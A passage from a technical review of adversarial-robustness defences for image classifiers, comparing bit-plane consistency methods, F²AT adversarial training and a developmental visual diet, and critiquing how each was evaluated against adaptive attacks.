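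Liu and Zhou tested the method on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under attack rose from 8.72% to 85.99%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Their abstract omits the attacks, the budgets and the rule for combining the outputs. However, 85.99% is implausibly high for a strong white-box attack at 8/255, since it is 12 points above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench. More likely, the attacks were weak or small, or targeted only the ordinary network. BPFC also keeps about 80% accuracy on adversarial examples made for other networks. Liu, Dong and Zhou (2022), a 17-page journal article with the same title, is the better starting point for rebuilding the method.

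An attacker who knows the scheme has to find one image that fools the whole combination. If the defence averages the classifiers' outputs, the attacker can run PGD on that average. If it takes a vote, the attacker can search using the average and then test the result on the real vote, as Tramèr and colleagues did against EMPIR. Yu, Yu and Li (2019) also attach extra outputs to a network in *AuxBlocks*, and acknowledge that defences based on gradient masking fail once the attacker knows about them.

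Slicing an image into bits causes this kind of masking because each bit stays constant over a range of brightness and then jumps. An attacker can easily handle plane 7, which switches on only once, at 128, by replacing the jump with a ramp. Plane 6 is on from 64 to 127 and again from 192 to 255. Brightening a pixel from 60 to 64 switches its bit on, but brightening one from 120 to 128 switches it off, so a substitute that always slopes upwards would often steer the attack in the wrong direction.

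The attacker can avoid the problem by computing the gradient of the loss L with respect to each bit. At a budget of 8 levels, a pixel at v has at most 17 permitted values v′, and the estimated increase in the loss for each one is

Σ_b (bit_b(v′) − bit_b(v)) · ∂L/∂bit_b + (v′ − v) · ∂L/∂v

The sum covers the bit-plane classifiers, and the last term covers the ordinary network. The attacker moves each pixel to the value with the highest estimate, recomputes the gradients and repeats.

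*Beware the Black-Box* describes an adaptive black-box attack that doesn't require access to the weights. The attacker submits images to the defended classifier, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, and makes adversarial examples for the substitute. This is a harder test than using examples made for an unrelated network, because the substitute is trained to imitate the combined decision.

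### Adversarial training with a loss on the high bits

*F2AT* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) proposes Feature-Focusing Adversarial Training, which does train on adversarial examples. The method splits each attacked image into a high image, containing the highest K bit planes, and a low image, containing the rest. Qian and colleagues set K to 2, so an attacked pixel at 108 becomes 64 in the high image and 44 in the low one. The high image has only four brightness values, which makes it coarser than BPFC's copies for CIFAR-10, and the method adds no noise to soften the bin edges.

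The loss has three parts:

- the cross-entropy on the attacked image, as in ordinary adversarial training
- a term that rewards features of the attacked image for depending on the high image more than on the low one, with weight 0.1
- a margin term computed on the high image alone, with weight 1.

Qian and colleagues measure dependence by mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They argue that the information in the two images approximately adds up to the information in the whole, so that training can weight each part separately. This fails when a feature combines high and low bits. Suppose one high bit and one low bit are each evenly random, and a feature is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither bit alone gives any information about the feature, but together they determine it. The loss could therefore miss a feature that an attacker can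 flip by changing a low bit. BPFC's loss avoids this problem in principle, because it compares the network's final outputs.

If h is the high image, the margin term is approximately

log Σ exp(g_j(h)) − g_y(h), over all j ≠ y

which is small when the correct class y has a much larger logit than its rivals. An earlier version used only the largest logit instead of the smooth sum. It raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, and Qian and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to weak attacks. As with BPFC's variant based on absolute differences, a developer who tested only with PGD would have chosen the wrong loss.

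Qian and colleagues compared F²AT with four forms of adversarial training: PGD training, TRADES, MART and SEAT. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with AutoAttack at 8/255. WRN-34-10 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

| Training method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 77.59 | 42.93 | 85.61 | 44.56 |
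| TRADES | 80.52 | 46.06 | 85.45 | 50.16 |
| MART | 79.97 | 46.18 | 83.70 | 49.44 |
| SEAT | 79.91 | 45.39 | 84.35 | 50.05 |
| F²AT | 80.56 | 46.54 | 85.64 | 50.53 |

F²AT beats PGD training by 3.6 points under AutoAttack on the smaller network and by 6.0 on the larger one. With a ResNet-18, it also gains 3.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it leads the next best method by less than 0.4 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. TRADES results on the larger network, for example, varied by 1.8 points.

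The PGD baseline is also weak. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 of Sriramanan and colleagues did better on both measures, and their TRADES network beat F²AT on both. Even their guided single-step training was slightly more robust than F²AT, with about the same clean accuracy. F²AT still generates adversarial examples and also needs an extra forward pass for the high image, so it saves no computation.

The bit planes probably do not contribute to the gain in robustness. Qian and colleagues varied K on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. At K = 8, the high image is the whole attacked image and the low image is empty, so there is no split.

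| Planes in the high image (K) | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.40 | 49.77 | 46.18 |
| 4 | 81.66 | 49.71 | 45.73 |
| 6 | 81.81 | 49.59 | 45.92 |
| 8 (no split) | 80.73 | 50.34 | 46.66 |

The version without a split is the most robust, though only by half a point under AutoAttack. Splitting at K = 2 seems to add 1.7 points of clean accuracy, but this gain is uncertain because the main comparison has a different result for what appears to be the same setting. There, a ResNet-18 with K = 2 has a clean accuracy of 80.56%, which is 1.8 points lower than in this table. That difference is larger than the apparent gain from splitting.

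Another ablation looks more favourable. Qian and colleagues dropped the dependence term and computed the margin on clean images instead of high images, which reduced clean accuracy by 1.80 points and accuracy under PGD by 2.26 points. But this makes two changes at once, and the second replaces attacked images with clean ones. That replacement, rather than anything to do with bit planes, may have caused the loss of robustness.

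Qian and colleagues also showed that ordinarily trained networks recover much of their accuracy when they classify only the high planes of an attacked image. However, the attacks targeted the network without slicing, the same weak test that made earlier rounding defences look effective.

F²AT works less well at larger budgets. Under 10-step PGD at 16/255, its accuracy falls below that of TRADES and MART, possibly because the high bit planes become less reliable as the attack grows. With K = 2 and evenly spread pixel values, raising a pixel by 8 levels changes at least one of its two highest bits about one time in eight, and raising it by 16 does so about one time in four.

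### The developmental visual diet

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) train a network on a "developmental visual diet" (DVD) of images that at first imitate a newborn's vision and gradually improve to adult quality. They use the ordinary training objective and no adversarial examples, and the finished network classifies unmodified images. In the main version, DVD-B, each epoch represents two months of life, so the images reach the quality of a 25-year-old's vision after 150 epochs.

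Lu and colleagues change three properties of the images, using measurements of human vision at different ages.

- **Acuity.** They blur the image. For a picture 100 pixels wide, the blur has a standard deviation of 4 pixels at one thirtieth of normal acuity and 0.13 pixels at normal acuity.
- **Contrast.** They split the image into waves of different widths with a Fourier transform, delete the weak ones and rebuild the image.
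- **Colour.** They mix the image with a grey version and reduce the share of grey over time.

For DVD-B, the contrast step deletes every wave whose power is below

T = 0.0001 · P_max · (1 − C) / max(t/150, 1)

where P_max is the power of the strongest wave, t is the age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold falls to zero as C approaches 1. This step is the closest to discarding low bits, since both remove weak detail. But quantisation changes bright and dark pixels alike, while the contrast step leaves strong waves exactly as they were.

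Lu and colleagues mainly aimed to make networks recognise objects by shape instead of texture, and tested this with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape in 34% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture, and DVD-B did so in 83%. Clean accuracy fell from 62.99% to about 58.7%.

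DVD-B also did better under attack. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the largest budget tested. FGM is a variant of FGSM that uses the gradient itself, not just its signs.

| Attack | Largest budget | Ordinary training | DVD-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.001 | 17 | 40 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 11 | 39 |
| FGM | 0.3 | 13 | 32 |

The FGSM and PGD budgets are tiny. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one 8-bit level, or one thirty-first of the usual 8/255. Saving the attacked picture as an 8-bit image would round such a change away. Yet the change appears to make DVD-B misclassify about a third of the images it would otherwise classify correctly, so its accuracy at 8/255 is probably close to zero. BPFC kept about 13% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, probably at 8/255.

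Lu and colleagues also compared DVD-B with networks trained on PGD examples at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks resisted white-box attacks well but did worse than DVD-B under Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise, which the paper calls black-box attacks. DVD-B was about twice as accurate as the adversarially trained networks under the strongest impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Resistance to such noise is useful for a camera with a faulty sensor, but it is little evidence that DVD-B would resist a deliberate attacker.

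The white-box tests stop at 0.001, so they also leave out most of the range where the networks trained at 1/255 and 4/255 should have an advantage. Lu and colleagues call DVD a competitive alternative to adversarial training. That is fair for noise and several kinds of image damage, and DVD-B took 4.62 times less computing time. But they have no evidence that DVD is competitive against adversarial examples at the usual perturbation budgets.

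Their controls help explain where the improvement comes from. Of the three changes, contrast gave the strongest protection against attacks when used alone, and using all three gave the best results overall. Networks trained with the stages in shuffled order relied less on shape than those trained in chronological order. This control measured the use of shape and texture, so it does not establish that the order matters for adversarial robustness.

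### What this means for consistency across bit depths

The comparison of different values of K in F²AT is the most relevant to BPFC, because it varies only how many bits the network has to rely on. In that comparison, separating high bits from low ones did not improve robustness. However, these networks had already been trained on adversarial examples, which may leave little for coarse images to add. F²AT also differs from BPFC in that it trains the network to classify the coarse image correctly, rather than to produce the same logits as on the full image.

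F²AT is therefore useful evidence on a variant that Addepalli and colleagues did not report, in which the classification loss also applies to the coarse copy. In F²AT, even a high image with four brightness values did not reduce clean accuracy, at least within adversarial training.

Qian and colleagues came close to testing the idea without adversarial examples. They retrained a network with their loss on clean images and reached 93.83% clean accuracy, but they did not report its accuracy under attack. Running AutoAttack on it would give a direct comparison with BPFC. If its robust accuracy were near zero, training for correct labels on the high bits would not be enough to make a network robust, and BPFC's robustness would have to come from matching the logits.

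Liu and Zhou also use bit planes, but they change the network's input and add further classifiers, so their results can't isolate the effect of consistency. The developmental visual diet (DVD) shares only its motivation with BPFC. Like *Ensemble everything everywhere*, it trains on degraded images without penalising differences between the network's outputs for coarse and detailed versions of an image. DVD also removes its restrictions as training goes on, so nothing in the later epochs stops the network from learning to depend on fine detail, whereas BPFC penalises that dependence most heavily at the end.
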